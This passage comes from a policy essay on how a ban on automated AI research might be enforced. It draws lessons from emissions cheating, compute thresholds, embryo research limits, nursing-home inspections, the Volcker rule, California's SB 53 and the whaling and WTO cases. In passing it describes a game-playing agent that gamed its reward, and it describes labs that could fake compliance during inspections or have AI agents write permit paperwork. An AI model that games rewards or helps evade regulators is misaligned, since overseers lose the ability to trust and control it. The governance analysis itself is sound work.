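The American accounting standards board replaced the test in 2003. Under the new rule, the company that would bear most of an entity's expected losses or receive most of its gains had to put the entity on its books. The board kept a numerical threshold but gave it less weight. Outside capital below 10% was presumed too little unless the company proved otherwise. Capital of 10% or more could still be too little, so a company could no longer keep an entity off its books just by finding an investor for the last fraction of a per cent.

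Volkswagen evaded a limit on diesel emissions by cheating on the test used to enforce it. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, where each car followed a fixed pattern of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. The software then turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The agency's first notice covered about 482,000 cars, and Volkswagen admitted that some 11 million worldwide contained the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment.

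Nvidia and Volkswagen both passed a numerical test, but only Volkswagen broke the law. American law set emission limits and separately prohibited "defeat devices", which weaken a car's emission controls in normal driving, so prosecutors could look beyond the test results. The 2022 chip rule had no equivalent clause, though tax laws often have one. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of the cost of buying back cars. From 2017 the European Union also tested new models on the road, which is more realistic than testing them in a laboratory. Because road conditions vary, it initially let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

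If a research ban relied on short inspections, laboratories could comply only while being inspected, much as Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits only during tests. A laboratory could give its agents routine work and put people in charge of the experiments during a two-week inspection, then switch back. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and looked at internal data covering a much longer period, and compliance would be harder to fake under a review like that. A laboratory could still time its projects around a yearly visit, so inspectors would need records from the months between visits.

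### Misspecified rules and training compute

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming it would finish the race. Instead, it scored more by driving in circles, hitting the same targets and crashing into other boats. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, uses this example to explain what happens when a law relies on a proxy that doesn't serve the law's purpose. A proxy can fail because people game it, because the drafters misjudged the technology, or because the technology changed.

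A 1992 law meant to make manufacturers of digital music recorders pay royalties failed almost completely and was obsolete in less than six years. Congress had digital tape machines in mind, and the law's definition of a digital music recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When an early MP3 player that copied music from computers came out, a federal appeals court held that the law didn't cover it. The judges recognised that any manufacturer could now escape the law by passing the music through a computer, but they thought the wording left them no choice.

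Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011. The same article describes how the state's first law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal it and start again.

The closest precedent for a limit on computing is the American control on exports of supercomputers in the 1990s. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary machines soon caught up, and foreign companies sold them freely. Officials raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, to 7,000 million in 1996 and to 12,300 million in 1999. They raised it three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million, about 436 times the original figure. By then buyers could get around the limit by linking many small, permitted computers into a cluster that outperformed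 most supercomputers, but the government kept using the same measure until 2006.

Legislators now use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess the model for serious risks and report serious incidents, among other duties. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its line ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework.

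*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, also from the Institute for Law and AI, sets out the advantages of a training compute threshold. Developers can estimate compute before training, unlike a model's abilities, and it is hard to manipulate. But compute is a proxy for ability, and ability is a proxy for risk, so a law based on compute can miss its purpose if either proxy is inaccurate.

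As with the limits in MIRI's draft treaty, better algorithms let models improve without crossing the line. Developers can also let a finished model work longer on each problem, or run many copies together, and neither law counts that as training. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives an early example of savings from better algorithms. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple model to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. If computing power became four times cheaper in those years, as the article's rule of thumb implies, the remaining 50-fold saving came mostly from better methods. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today would need 2 × 10²⁴ in four years, a fifth of the European threshold. Language models may not improve as quickly, but slower progress would have a similar effect.

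Cheaper computing also causes the opposite error, in which the threshold covers models that no longer worry anyone. A run that costs $100 million would cost $25 million after four years of the same price declines, so more companies with unremarkable models would cross the line. The threshold would still miss efficient models that should cause concern.

Californian legislators tried first to cover efficient models that fell below a computing threshold, then to exempt cheap ones that exceeded it. A draft of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any others that could be expected to perform as well as such a model had in 2024. After industry complained, legislators removed the performance comparison and required that training also cost at least $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked a federal reporting requirement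 with the same 10²⁶ threshold. California's 2025 law kept the threshold but counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. In Europe, the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation.

Even a well-maintained threshold does little to identify automated research, because it measures how a company made a model, not what the company does with it. A laboratory that trained a model with 10²⁶ operations and used it only to answer customers' questions would be above both thresholds. A laboratory that used a million copies of a smaller model to work on its next training algorithm could stay below them. The thousand overnight experiments in case B, at 2 × 10²¹ operations each, together come to a fifth of the European threshold. The code the engineer accepted in case A needs no training run.

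These laws also give little evidence of how hard companies would try to evade a compute limit. They require paperwork and testing, which cost a leading developer very little compared with the value of a better model. A limit that stopped the training itself, as in MIRI's draft treaty, would give companies a much stronger incentive to use smaller runs and methods that the definition didn't count.

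The Institute for Law and AI recommends that laws state their purpose in the text and that agencies review them regularly and be able to update them fast. It admits that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work and that many agencies treat reviews as a formality. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues more broadly that regulators who replace each measure as it wears out treat every failure as a separate technical problem, although the measures all fail because people are optimising against them. The sequence of chip rules fits that description, but BIS would still have been worse off if it had kept the 2022 test.

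### The fourteen-day limit on human embryos

Scientists have obeyed at least one numerical limit on research for decades. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990, and at least a dozen countries adopted the same one. In other countries, including the United States, many scientists followed it as a professional guideline. No laboratory is known to have broken it.

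The committee's members knew that embryos develop gradually and that no single day was obviously right, but they wrote that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". They had a biological reason for choosing 14 days. At about 15 days a faint line called the primitive streak appears, the first sign of the body's layout, and after that an embryo can't normally split into twins. The British statute requires researchers to stop when the streak appears, and treats it as having appeared after 14 days at the latest, not counting time in a freezer. An inspector can check compliance with a microscope and a dated record.

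Licensing made the rule easier to enforce. In Britain, nobody may create or keep an embryo for research without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which inspects laboratories and approves individual projects. Keeping one without a licence is a crime. The authority therefore knows who has embryos and why. A researcher who broke the rule would risk their career, and no reputable journal would publish the result.

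For a long time, the limit also barely restricted scientists because they couldn't reach it. Until 2016, they couldn't keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for much more than a week. That year, teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos developing for 12 to 13 days and then ended the experiments to stay within the limit.

On the day the results came out, three bioethics scholars called in the journal *Nature* for a review of the rule. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer experiments from its list of prohibited research and suggested that countries consider allowing them, after public discussion and with strict review of each project. The Dutch Health Council recommended a limit of 28 days in 2023, and the British authority did the same in 2024. Supporters of the change want to study the third and fourth weeks of development, when many miscarriages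 and birth defects begin. Opponents say scientists accepted the limit when it didn't restrict their work and want to move it now that it does. Both descriptions fit the history, but the teams in 2016 did stop, and those who want longer experiments have asked legislators for permission instead of going ahead without it.

A ban on automated AI research would start in a much weaker position. The leading companies are already at or near the line, and each expects to gain from crossing it. AI research has no equivalent of the primitive streak, as the disputes over Anthropic's threshold showed. Legislators could copy the licensing most directly, and Khanna's bill would do so.

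The drafters of the embryo rule also couldn't have foreseen that scientists would use stem cells to grow structures resembling early embryos. In 2023 a team in Israel published models similar to an embryo at day 14. Nobody fertilises an egg to make these models, so a count of days from fertilisation never starts, and in many countries the legal limit doesn't clearly apply. Researchers developed them partly because real embryos are scarce and the law restricts their use. In 2025 the stem cell society called for review of all such work and said that nobody should grow a model to the point where it might survive as a baby, but it didn't set a new limit in days.

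## Do broad standards hold up in domestic regulation?

A broad standard such as "reasonable" gives firms no exact limit to design a product just below. But people who prefer numerical limits think broad standards have worse faults, because officials interpret them inconsistently and firms bend them in their own favor. Researchers have seldom tested either claim. A UK government review of goals-based and rules-based regulation found little systematic research comparing the two, and noted that most systems in practice mix them. The most useful evidence comes from the regulation of nursing homes, company accounts and banks.

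### Inspecting nursing homes

In 1987 the Australian government introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes, negotiated with the states, the industry, unions and consumer groups. For example, homes had to provide a homelike environment, and staff had to respect residents' dignity. Critics dismissed the standards as "motherhood statements". Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, admit that they agreed with the critics at first and were embarrassed to describe the standards to American regulators. By 1986 the United States had more than 500 federal rules for nursing homes, and including state rules, most American inspectors had over a thousand to check.

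The researchers tested the Australian standards in about 50 homes. While a team of two or three government inspectors went round a home, an experienced nurse inspected it separately, and the two sides were not allowed to discuss the standards. Each side then rated the home "met", "action required" or "urgent action required" on each of the 31 standards. They gave the homelike environment the same rating in 88% of homes, and in 94% after comparing notes. The reliability coefficient for a home's total score was 0.93, where 1 means perfect consistency.

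American inspectors did much worse in most of the studies that Braithwaite and Braithwaite found. In Tennessee, two teams inspected the same 21 homes a day apart, and the second team cited only a quarter of the regulations that the first cited. In Wisconsin, state and federal inspectors agreed on 8% of the 437 faults they found in 20 homes, although their visits were about a month apart. The best American result came from 13 homes that two teams inspected at the same time, where they agreed on 58% of the faults.

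These percentages measure agreement somewhat differently from the Australian ones. Suppose two teams each cite a home under 20 of 500 rules, and five of those rules are the same. They agree on only a quarter of their citations but on 94% of the 500 rules, because neither team cited most of them. The Australian figures count agreement the second way, which gives the higher number. However, the Australian inspectors agreed about failures as often as about passes, so the method of counting probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

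Braithwaite and Braithwaite also watched 59 Australian inspections and 44 American ones. They concluded that nobody can check a thousand rules in one visit, so American inspectors formed a general impression of what was wrong and then looked for a rule to cite. "What will we call it? How about 1220 A?" one asked. The same problem could lead to three citations or none, depending on how hard the inspectors searched. Legislators had added detail to limit inspectors' discretion, but the detail gave inspectors more rules to choose from. Detailed checks also helped managers game the inspection. If inspectors count how many residents attend activities, managers can wheel in residents who are asleep.

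In Australia, the inspectors could discuss their evidence on every standard, and they had to explain their ratings to the home's managers. They had to agree only on whether the residents liked the food, not on what good food was. In addition, 93% of the country's directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards. When 410 of them rated their own homes, they were somewhat more generous than the inspectors but gave the same rating 92% of the time. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite, 1994), a related study of 410 homes, found that homes complied better when inspectors trusted the managers, though managers who mean to comply are probably also easier to trust.

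Two inspectors can agree and still be wrong if neither looked closely. American inspectors watched nurses hand out medicines and often found errors in 10% of cases or more. Australian inspectors didn't do this on their first visits, and they consistently missed such errors. Braithwaite and Braithwaite accept that the Australian method may be reliable only for problems that "shallow digging" can reveal. They also saw signs of serious inconsistency between Australian states, which their test did not cover. They warn that all the studies were small and flawed.

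A regulator of AI research would need to investigate more thoroughly than that. Two officials might easily agree that a human approved the new algorithm in case C, because the log records the approval, without asking how carefully anyone had checked it. They would also have nobody like the residents to ask, because the people a research ban is meant to protect are outside the laboratory and know nothing about its experiments.

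### Self-interest and vague words

Unlike nursing-home inspectors, company accountants often have money at stake in their judgments. Researchers have tested how accountants treat the same transaction under precise and less precise standards.

Many of these experiments use leases. A company that rents an aircraft for almost its whole working life has, in effect, bought it on credit. For decades, American accounting rules made the company report such a lease as debt if it met any of several tests. One test was whether the lease lasted at least 75% of the asset's life, which a company could avoid by signing a lease for 74%. Hunter, Rose and colleagues cite evidence in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* that companies with many reportable leases switched to other kinds of lease after the rules took effect.

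Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, asked chief financial officers to classify a lease under either a precise standard or a less precise one. Those with the less precise standard agreed with each other more, and fewer of them chose the treatment that made the company's accounts look better. A strong audit committee, the part of a board that oversees the accounts, made officers more careful under the precise standard but made no difference under the less precise one. A likely reason is that an officer who stays on the right side of the precise standard's 75% threshold can point to the rule, while one who relies on their own judgment has to persuade an auditor or regulator that it was reasonable.

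Hunter and colleagues showed that the result depends on incentives. They gave a lease case to 135 experienced preparers of accounts, more than half of them chief financial officers, and varied both the precision of the standard and whether the company rewarded short-term or long-term performance. With short-term rewards, people reported more aggressively under the precise standard, as before. With long-term rewards, the effect reversed, and people reported less inflated profits under the precise standard. AI companies racing to release the next model are probably closer to the short-term case, which is a mild argument for a broad standard, although a decision about a lease is very different from a decision about what agents may research.

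Vague words do give people room to favour themselves, often without noticing. In a 1990s experiment, the economist Linda Babcock and her colleagues gave people identical documents from a lawsuit over a road accident and asked them to guess what the judge would award. People assigned to the injured motorcyclist's side guessed higher than people on the driver's side, even though they could earn a bonus for accuracy. The gap was much smaller when people learned which side they were on only after reading the documents. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and *The Impact of Rule Precision, Information Ambiguity, and Conflicting Incentives* applies the theory to accounting and predicts that loose rules and unclear facts will both make the bias worse.

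But broader guidelines can also reduce the bias, as Peytcheva found in a 2018 experiment that Hunter and colleagues describe. She showed people a picture that could be a duck or a rabbit, and gave them a financial incentive to say it was a rabbit. The guidelines made no difference when the picture was fairly clear, but when it was ambiguous, fewer people said it was a rabbit under broad guidelines than under precise ones. In another experiment, Psaros and Trotman asked managers whether a company had to include a related entity in its accounts, the question that Enron had exploited. Slightly more of them left it out under precise rules than under broad ones.

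All this suggests that people are more honest under a vague standard if they expect to have to defend their decision. Otherwise, they have little reason to resist the answer that benefits them. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Schantl and Wagenhofer, 2021) reaches a related conclusion. In its mathematical model, principles give investors more relevant information than rules but are harder to enforce, and which is better depends on the penalties.

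### The Volcker rule

The closest American equivalent to a ban on automated research is the Volcker rule, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. It bans banks from "proprietary trading", or speculating with their own money, but allows them to hedge their risks and to act as market-makers, who stand ready to buy and sell so that customers can always trade.

Banned and permitted trades can look the same. Suppose a bank buys $10 million of corporate bonds on Monday and sells them at a profit on Thursday. The trade was legal if the bank bought the bonds because it expected customers to want them, but illegal if it was betting that the price would rise. Press and Berlau (2017), in *The Case against the Volcker Rule*, written for a free-market think tank, argue that only the traders know which it was, so regulators have to guess. A laboratory's safety research in case D raises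 the same problem, because the agents might run the same experiments to speed up training.

The law covers accounts based on their purpose, including those that a bank uses "principally for the purpose of selling in the near term". In 2013 regulators added a rebuttable presumption that a bank was trading for short-term profit if it held an investment for fewer than 60 days. The bank then had to prove that it wasn't.

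The Federal Reserve and four other agencies later decided that the presumption caught too much. *Revisions to Prohibitions and Restrictions on Proprietary Trading* gives the example of a bank's foreign branch that buys a government bond that matures in less than 60 days, because local regulations require it to hold such bonds. Banks also complained that the presumption was hard to rebut.

In 2018, the agencies proposed a clearer test that would cover every investment a bank records at its current market value. Banks objected that this would include more than $400 billion of debt securities and many long-term investments. To soften the test, the agencies also proposed to presume that a trading desk was complying if its profits or losses stayed within $25 million over 90 days. Critics replied that banks would split their trades among several desks. The agencies dropped both ideas.

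In 2019 regulators reversed the Volcker Rule's presumption about short-term trading. If a bank now holds an investment for at least 60 days and keeps most of the risk, regulators presume that it isn't trading for short-term profit, but they presume nothing about shorter holdings. Banks with large trading businesses use a different definition, taken from the rules on how much capital they need. The threshold stayed at 60 days, but the burden of proof moved from banks, which hold most of the evidence, to supervisors. Better Markets' *Volcker Rule Fact Sheet* (2019) objected that supervisors would now have to prove a forbidden purpose with fewer documents from the banks.

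To help judge traders' intentions, supervisors made large banks report metrics for their trading desks, such as how long each desk had held its investments and how much of its trading was with customers. A desk that rarely dealt with customers and held its investments for months would have had trouble passing as a market-maker. The 2019 changes removed or replaced several metrics and limited the reporting to banks with the most trading, according to *Volcker Rule* (2019), a bulletin from the OCC, the agency that supervises national banks.

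Reporting seems to have changed what banks did. *Banks as Regulated Traders* (Falato, Iercosan and Zikes, 2021) used confidential data on the weekly trading profits of 13 American banks, which held about 90% of the industry's trading assets. Before regulators completed the rule, the banks tended to lose money when the stock market fell. Afterwards this link disappeared, and the economists estimate that the banks' exposure fell by up to $13 billion. Because the reporting duty reached different banks at different times over two and a half years, the economists could compare banks that already had to report with banks that didn't yet. They found that reporting accounted for between half and two-thirds of the total effect. The metrics that regulators dropped in 2019 included the banks' sensitivity to such market risks.

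The three economists work for the Federal Reserve, which helps to enforce the rule, but other evidence broadly supports them. *Impact of the Volcker Rule on the Trading Revenue* (Modig, Inanoglu and Lynch, 2025), also Federal Reserve research, covers the 21 largest trading firms during 100 days of the COVID-19 crisis. The firms' profits appeared to come from fees and the gap between buying and selling prices, not from bets on the market. Press and Berlau cite a contrary study by Keppo and Korte, who found that the banks most affected by the rule had increased their trading risk. Americans for Financial Reform (2015), a group that campaigns for strict regulation, complained that banks' trading revenue had barely fallen and that the public couldn't see how regulators applied the rule. Falato and colleagues also found little change in revenue, but it varied less, as it would if banks had replaced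 bets with fees.

Banks also moved some of their risk. Falato and colleagues found that banks became more exposed to the dollar's exchange rate once they had to report, probably because the rule exempts some currency trading. Whitehead (2017), a law professor, told Congress that hedge funds and other less regulated firms had taken over the speculation that banks gave up. If a research ban covered only the largest laboratories, their agents' work could likewise move to smaller companies.

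The rule may have discouraged legal trading too. *The Volcker Rule and corporate bond market making in times of stress* (Bao, O'Hara and Zhou, 2018) studied bonds whose credit ratings had just fallen, when many investors want to sell. It found that these bonds became harder to trade after the rule because banks did less market-making and other dealers didn't fill the gap. An earlier version, *The Volcker Rule and Market-Making in Times of Stress* (2016), had found that other dealers partly filled the gap. Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR Response to Federal Reserve Discussion Paper* (2017) objected that the economists had examined only 687 bonds over eleven years, when about 8,000 different bonds trade on a typical day.

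Defenders of the rule, such as the think tank Center for American Progress, cite a Securities and Exchange Commission report that found trading costs had fallen for many kinds of investment. Both findings could be right, because bonds can be cheap to trade on most days and still be hard to sell in a crisis. *The Effects of the Volcker Rule on Corporate Bond Trading* also explains that the rule's effect is hard to isolate because other banking regulations changed in the same years. If the rule did reduce legal market-making, that fits Craswell and Calfee's prediction that uncertainty can make firms too careful. A laboratory that feared prosecution might similarly drop safety research that closely resembled the banned kind.

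### California's reports on internal use

California already applies a broad standard to how AI companies use their own models. Under SB 53, its 2025 frontier AI law, the largest developers must send the state's emergency services office, Cal OES, "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months by default.

The law doesn't specify what the summary must contain. Companies don't have to attach their data or formally certify that the summary is accurate, though the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *How Should AI Companies Approach Internal Use Reporting Under SB 53?*, a guide for technical staff, warns that a vague and barely informative report could comply with the letter of the law.

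Suppose agents invented the new algorithm in case C, and the company's safety team wrote 80 pages on whether such work could get out of control. The company could apparently comply by sending one accurate paragraph saying the team judged the risk to be low. If the team had never assessed the risk, the company would have nothing to summarise, so a company that preferred to say little would have a reason to assess less.

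The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a fuller report could include the share of computing power that goes to AI-directed research, any evidence of faster development, the agents' permissions, and near misses. These would work much like the banks' trading metrics. Cal OES could publish a template, but the institute doubts that it could force companies to use it. Companies can promise more detail in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires them to publish, and those promises bind them until they change the framework. The duty to report incidents is also narrow, and the institute thinks the attack on Hugging Face probably didn't qualify.

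*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies more gaps in SB 53. The law refers to using a model "extensively" inside a company but doesn't define the word. It also doesn't specify which changes to a model require an update between reports, although a company can keep retraining an internal model without ever releasing a new version. Nobody independently checks the summaries. New York's RAISE Act has the same gaps, but it requires developers to register, so officials at least know which companies to ask.

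The summaries are confidential, so the public can't tell how informative they have been. The closest public evidence is Anthropic's August risk report. The private version put the company's speed-up just under its threshold of two, but an official who read only a summary of the public version would not have known that.

Cal OES has few of the advantages that made standards work elsewhere. Australian inspectors included trained nurses, who went back to homes with problems and could talk to anyone there. Bank supervisors had years of contact with the same few firms and could see detailed trading data. Cal OES is still building its expertise, and it sees what companies choose to put in their summaries. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were much more like a bank examination, but depended on the company's permission. If California banned research that would "greatly accelerate" AI, its officials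 could not tell from the companies' summaries whether a company had broken the law.

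## What happens when an international tribunal applies a vague prohibition?

California can take a company to court, but a treaty binds governments. They usually have to agree before a tribunal can judge them, and no police force will enforce the ruling. Even so, international judges have had to decide a question much like the one a research ban would raise. In 2014 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, ruled on whether Japan was killing whales in the Antarctic "for purposes of scientific research".

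### Whaling in the Antarctic

Under the 1946 whaling convention, member states set catch limits through the International Whaling Commission (IWC). In 1982 they set every limit for commercial whaling at zero, which is a clear, fixed rule. But Article VIII of the convention lets any government issue permits to kill whales for scientific research, in whatever numbers it "thinks fit". The convention doesn't define scientific research, and it allows the permit holder to sell the meat.

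Japan accepted the zero limit in 1986 and began a research programme called JARPA the following season. Its whalers killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales in 18 years. In 2005 Japan started a larger programme, JARPA II, with yearly targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia sued in May 2010. Nobody disputed that the targets were above the limit, so the case depended almost entirely on the vague exemption. If a ban on automated AI research exempted safety work, disputes would likewise depend on the meaning of "safety".

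The ICJ's summary of its judgment, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), sets out the test that the judges devised. Australia had offered a four-part definition of scientific research, which included peer review and a testable question. The judges rejected it as one expert's idea of good science and declined to write another. Instead, they split the treaty's phrase "for purposes of scientific research" into two questions. They first considered whether the whaling programme involved scientific research, and decided that it broadly did. They then considered whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research, which depended on whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

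The judges looked at the scale of the killing, how Japan had chosen its sample sizes, how many whales it actually caught, what it published and whether it worked with other scientists. They did not rate the aims, require the best possible design or try to work out what Japanese officials privately wanted. Because Japan had issued the permits, the judges expected it to explain them.

The sample sizes hurt Japan's case most. One aim was to detect changes in the share of adult female minke whales that were pregnant. The ICJ's full judgment reproduces calculations by Japan's scientists, who needed 663 whales a year to detect a fall of 1.5% a year from a starting level of 90% if the study lasted six years, but only 87 a year if it lasted twelve. The six-year study would take 3,978 whales in total and the twelve-year study 1,044. Over six years, they needed 1,617 whales a year to detect a fall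 of 1% and 348 to detect a fall of 2%. Japan could therefore justify almost any number by adjusting the study's length and precision. Its choices kept producing sample sizes near 850 whales a year, and it gave little explanation for most of those choices. The judges thought this supported Australia's claim that Japan had picked the sample size first.

For the other two species, Japan used the twelve-year period and a target of 50 whales each, though it had stated in its own plan that one of the measurements needed at least 131 whales.

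The catches didn't match the plan either. Whalers took 853 minke whales in the first season, but the average was about 450 a year, and in 2012–13 they took 103. They killed 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks. Japan blamed a fire on its main ship and sabotage by activists, and added that smaller catches could still yield useful results over a longer period. The judges accepted that sabotage might explain some of the shortfall, but reasoned that if 450 minke whales a year were enough, Japan had not needed to plan for 850.

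By then the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales. Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, one using data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither concerned the programme's aims. The judges accepted that some of the data required killing whales, but found no sign that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace part of the killing. The head of Japan's fisheries agency had also told a parliamentary committee that the programme "was necessary to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat".

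The court held by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside Article VIII. It ordered Japan to revoke them and to issue no more for JARPA II.

The four dissenting judges disagreed with the majority mainly about who had to prove what. Judge Abraham wrote that the majority's doubts about the programme were not enough to rule against Japan. He would have done so only if the programme's methods were plainly mismatched with its aims. Judge Owada argued that a court should presume a government is acting in good faith, and that Australia should have had to prove the programme was unreasonable. Judge Yusuf thought the IWC's Scientific Committee was the proper body to review a research design. Judge Bennouna objected that the majority had found a breach of limits on commercial whaling without showing that the programme was commercial.

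Owada also traced the phrase "objectively reasonable" to a World Trade Organization dispute over beef hormones. Judges in that dispute had used it to stop panels from substituting their own scientific judgment for a government's. Owada thought the ICJ borrowed the phrase but made the substitution it was meant to prevent.

The dissenters are probably right that the case could have gone the other way if Australia had carried the burden of proof. But only Japan knew how it had arrived at 850, so a strong presumption in its favour would have rewarded it for explaining little. An AI laboratory would have the same advantage over an inspector. Drafters of a research ban might do better to spend time deciding who must produce the evidence than defining research.

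The court's method would also work for the safety research in case D. Suppose a laboratory states in its plan that agents need 2,000 experiments to test a way of making models more honest, and the agents run 40,000, most of which also make training faster. A tribunal could demand a reason for the other 38,000 without first defining safety research.

### Japan's reply

Japan obeyed the order and killed no whales in the Antarctic the next season. It then designed a new programme, NEWREP-A. The Japan Fisheries Agency's *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* lists each of the court's criticisms with Japan's answer under it. The programme would last 12 years, with a review after six. It included a study of methods that don't kill whales, reasons for the sample size, a backup plan for small catches and a promise to publish more.

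Japan dropped fin and humpback whales and set a target of 333 minke whales a year, about 60% below the old target but more than three times its 2012–13 catch. *Whaling body experts question Japan's new Antartic plan* (2015) reports that an expert panel of the IWC found in April 2015 that the proposal had not demonstrated a need to kill whales. Japan made some revisions and sent its ships south at the end of that year. According to the Japanese campaign group IKAN, the member states had by then adopted a resolution that added the court's criteria to the IWC's review of permits, but Japan opposed it and was not legally bound by it.

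Australia could not easily sue again after October 2015, when Japan stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over disputes about research on, or exploitation of, the living resources of the sea. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explained the change by pointing to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which has its own procedures for disputes. The ILA Reporter's *Whaling Case Revisited* (2015) interpreted the change as an attempt to prevent another challenge to Japan's whaling.

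Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the whaling convention. It withdrew on 30 June 2019 and began commercial whaling the next day in its coastal waters and exclusive economic zone, according to the Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020). The catch limits published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs for those waters total 437 whales a year across four species. Japan also stopped whaling in the Antarctic, as Australia had wanted.

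It is hard to say how much of this the court caused. Japan's official reasons for leaving concerned the IWC's long refusal to allow commercial whaling, and the Institute of Cetacean Research, which ran the hunts, describes NEWREP-A as preparation for such whaling. The ruling did make the research exemption harder to use, but Japan also learned from it what a reasonable programme should look like on paper. Firms game a numerical limit by changing the product, as Nvidia did with its chips, whereas a government can game a standard by improving its paperwork. A laboratory could do the same to get a research permit, and could have its AI agents write the paperwork.

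### How a trade dispute works

The ICJ could not have penalized Japan for ignoring its ruling. The World Trade Organization (WTO) can impose penalties, and its members cannot exclude particular subjects from its dispute procedure. Many of its rules are standards, such as a ban on "unjustifiable" discrimination between countries.

A government that thinks another has broken the rules must first hold talks with it. If the talks fail after 60 days, it can ask for a panel, usually of three experts, to hear the case. Brazil is at this stage in a dispute with the United States over tariffs. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that the two governments held talks on 25 September and that the United States objected to a panel on 24 November. By objecting, a government can block the first request for a panel but not the second.

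After the panel reports, either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and assigns three members to each case. WTO members then adopt the ruling unless all of them, including the winner, vote against it. The loser gets a "reasonable period" to change its law. If the sides disagree about whether the change is enough, another panel, normally with the same experts, reviews it. If the loser still doesn't comply, the winner can ask permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. An arbitrator limits the retaliation to the value of the trade the winner is losing.

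The beef dispute, known as *EC–Hormones*, shows how long a losing party can keep a case going. The European Community had banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. WTO rules let governments choose how much risk to accept in food, but require their measures to be "based on" a risk assessment. In 1998, the Appellate Body held that the European studies did not support the ban because they did not specifically cover the residues that hormones used for growth leave in meat.

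| Step | Time limit or guideline | American complaint about beef hormones |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 60 days | Requested in January 1996 |
| Panel | 6 months, or 9 at most | Set up in May 1996; reported in August 1997 |
| Appeal | 60 days, or 90 at most | Decided in January 1998 |
| Time to comply | Up to about 15 months | Ended in May 1999 |
| Compliance review | 90 days | Not used |
| Arbitration over retaliation | 60 days | $116.8 million a year, set in July 1999 |

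The Europeans kept the ban. The United States put 100% tariffs on Roquefort cheese, truffles and other European foods, and Canada retaliated too. In 2003 the European Union passed a revised ban, based on new studies, and declared that it had complied. The Americans disagreed and left the tariffs in place. A second case, over those tariffs, ended in 2008 after four years without a decision on whether the new ban was legal. In 2009 the two sides agreed that the United States would phase out its tariffs and Europe would admit more beef from untreated cattle. The EU still bans hormone-treated beef.

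Europe had in effect accepted retaliation as the price of breaking the rule. A penalty based on lost trade would be much too low to enforce a ban on automated research. A government that expected such research to add tens of billions of dollars to its economy would not stop for $116.8 million a year. An arbitrator would also struggle to calculate the right amount, because the harm would be a risk to everyone rather than one country's lost sales.

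### How often losers comply

Supporters of the WTO commonly cite compliance rates of 80 to 90%. Wilson, then head of the WTO's legal affairs division, reviewed the first twelve years of rulings in *Compliance by WTO Members with Adverse WTO Dispute Settlement Rulings* (2007). He found that almost every losing government had promised to comply and most had done so.

Such figures depend on what counts as compliance. Suppose that in 100 lost cases, the loser eventually changes its law in 85 but meets the deadline in only 50, and the winner complains that the change is inadequate in 30 of the 85. The compliance rate is 85% if any change counts, 50% if the loser must meet the deadline, and 55% if changes the winner complains about are excluded. *EC–Hormones* could count as compliance in 2003, a settlement in 2009 or a failure to this day. At the meeting in November 2026 where Brazil asked for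 its panel, the United States was still presenting status reports on a ruling about Japanese steel that the WTO had adopted in 2001.

A stricter definition would require trade to recover. In *Do WTO Disputes Actually Increase Trade?*, Chaudoin, Kucik and Pelc (2016) found little evidence that losing governments went on to import more of the disputed goods. The rulings may still have been useful, since trade in a product can fall for other reasons and some rulings may have prevented worse barriers. But a government can change the wording of a law and keep most of its effect, just as a lab under a research ban could rename its agents' projects and continue the same work.

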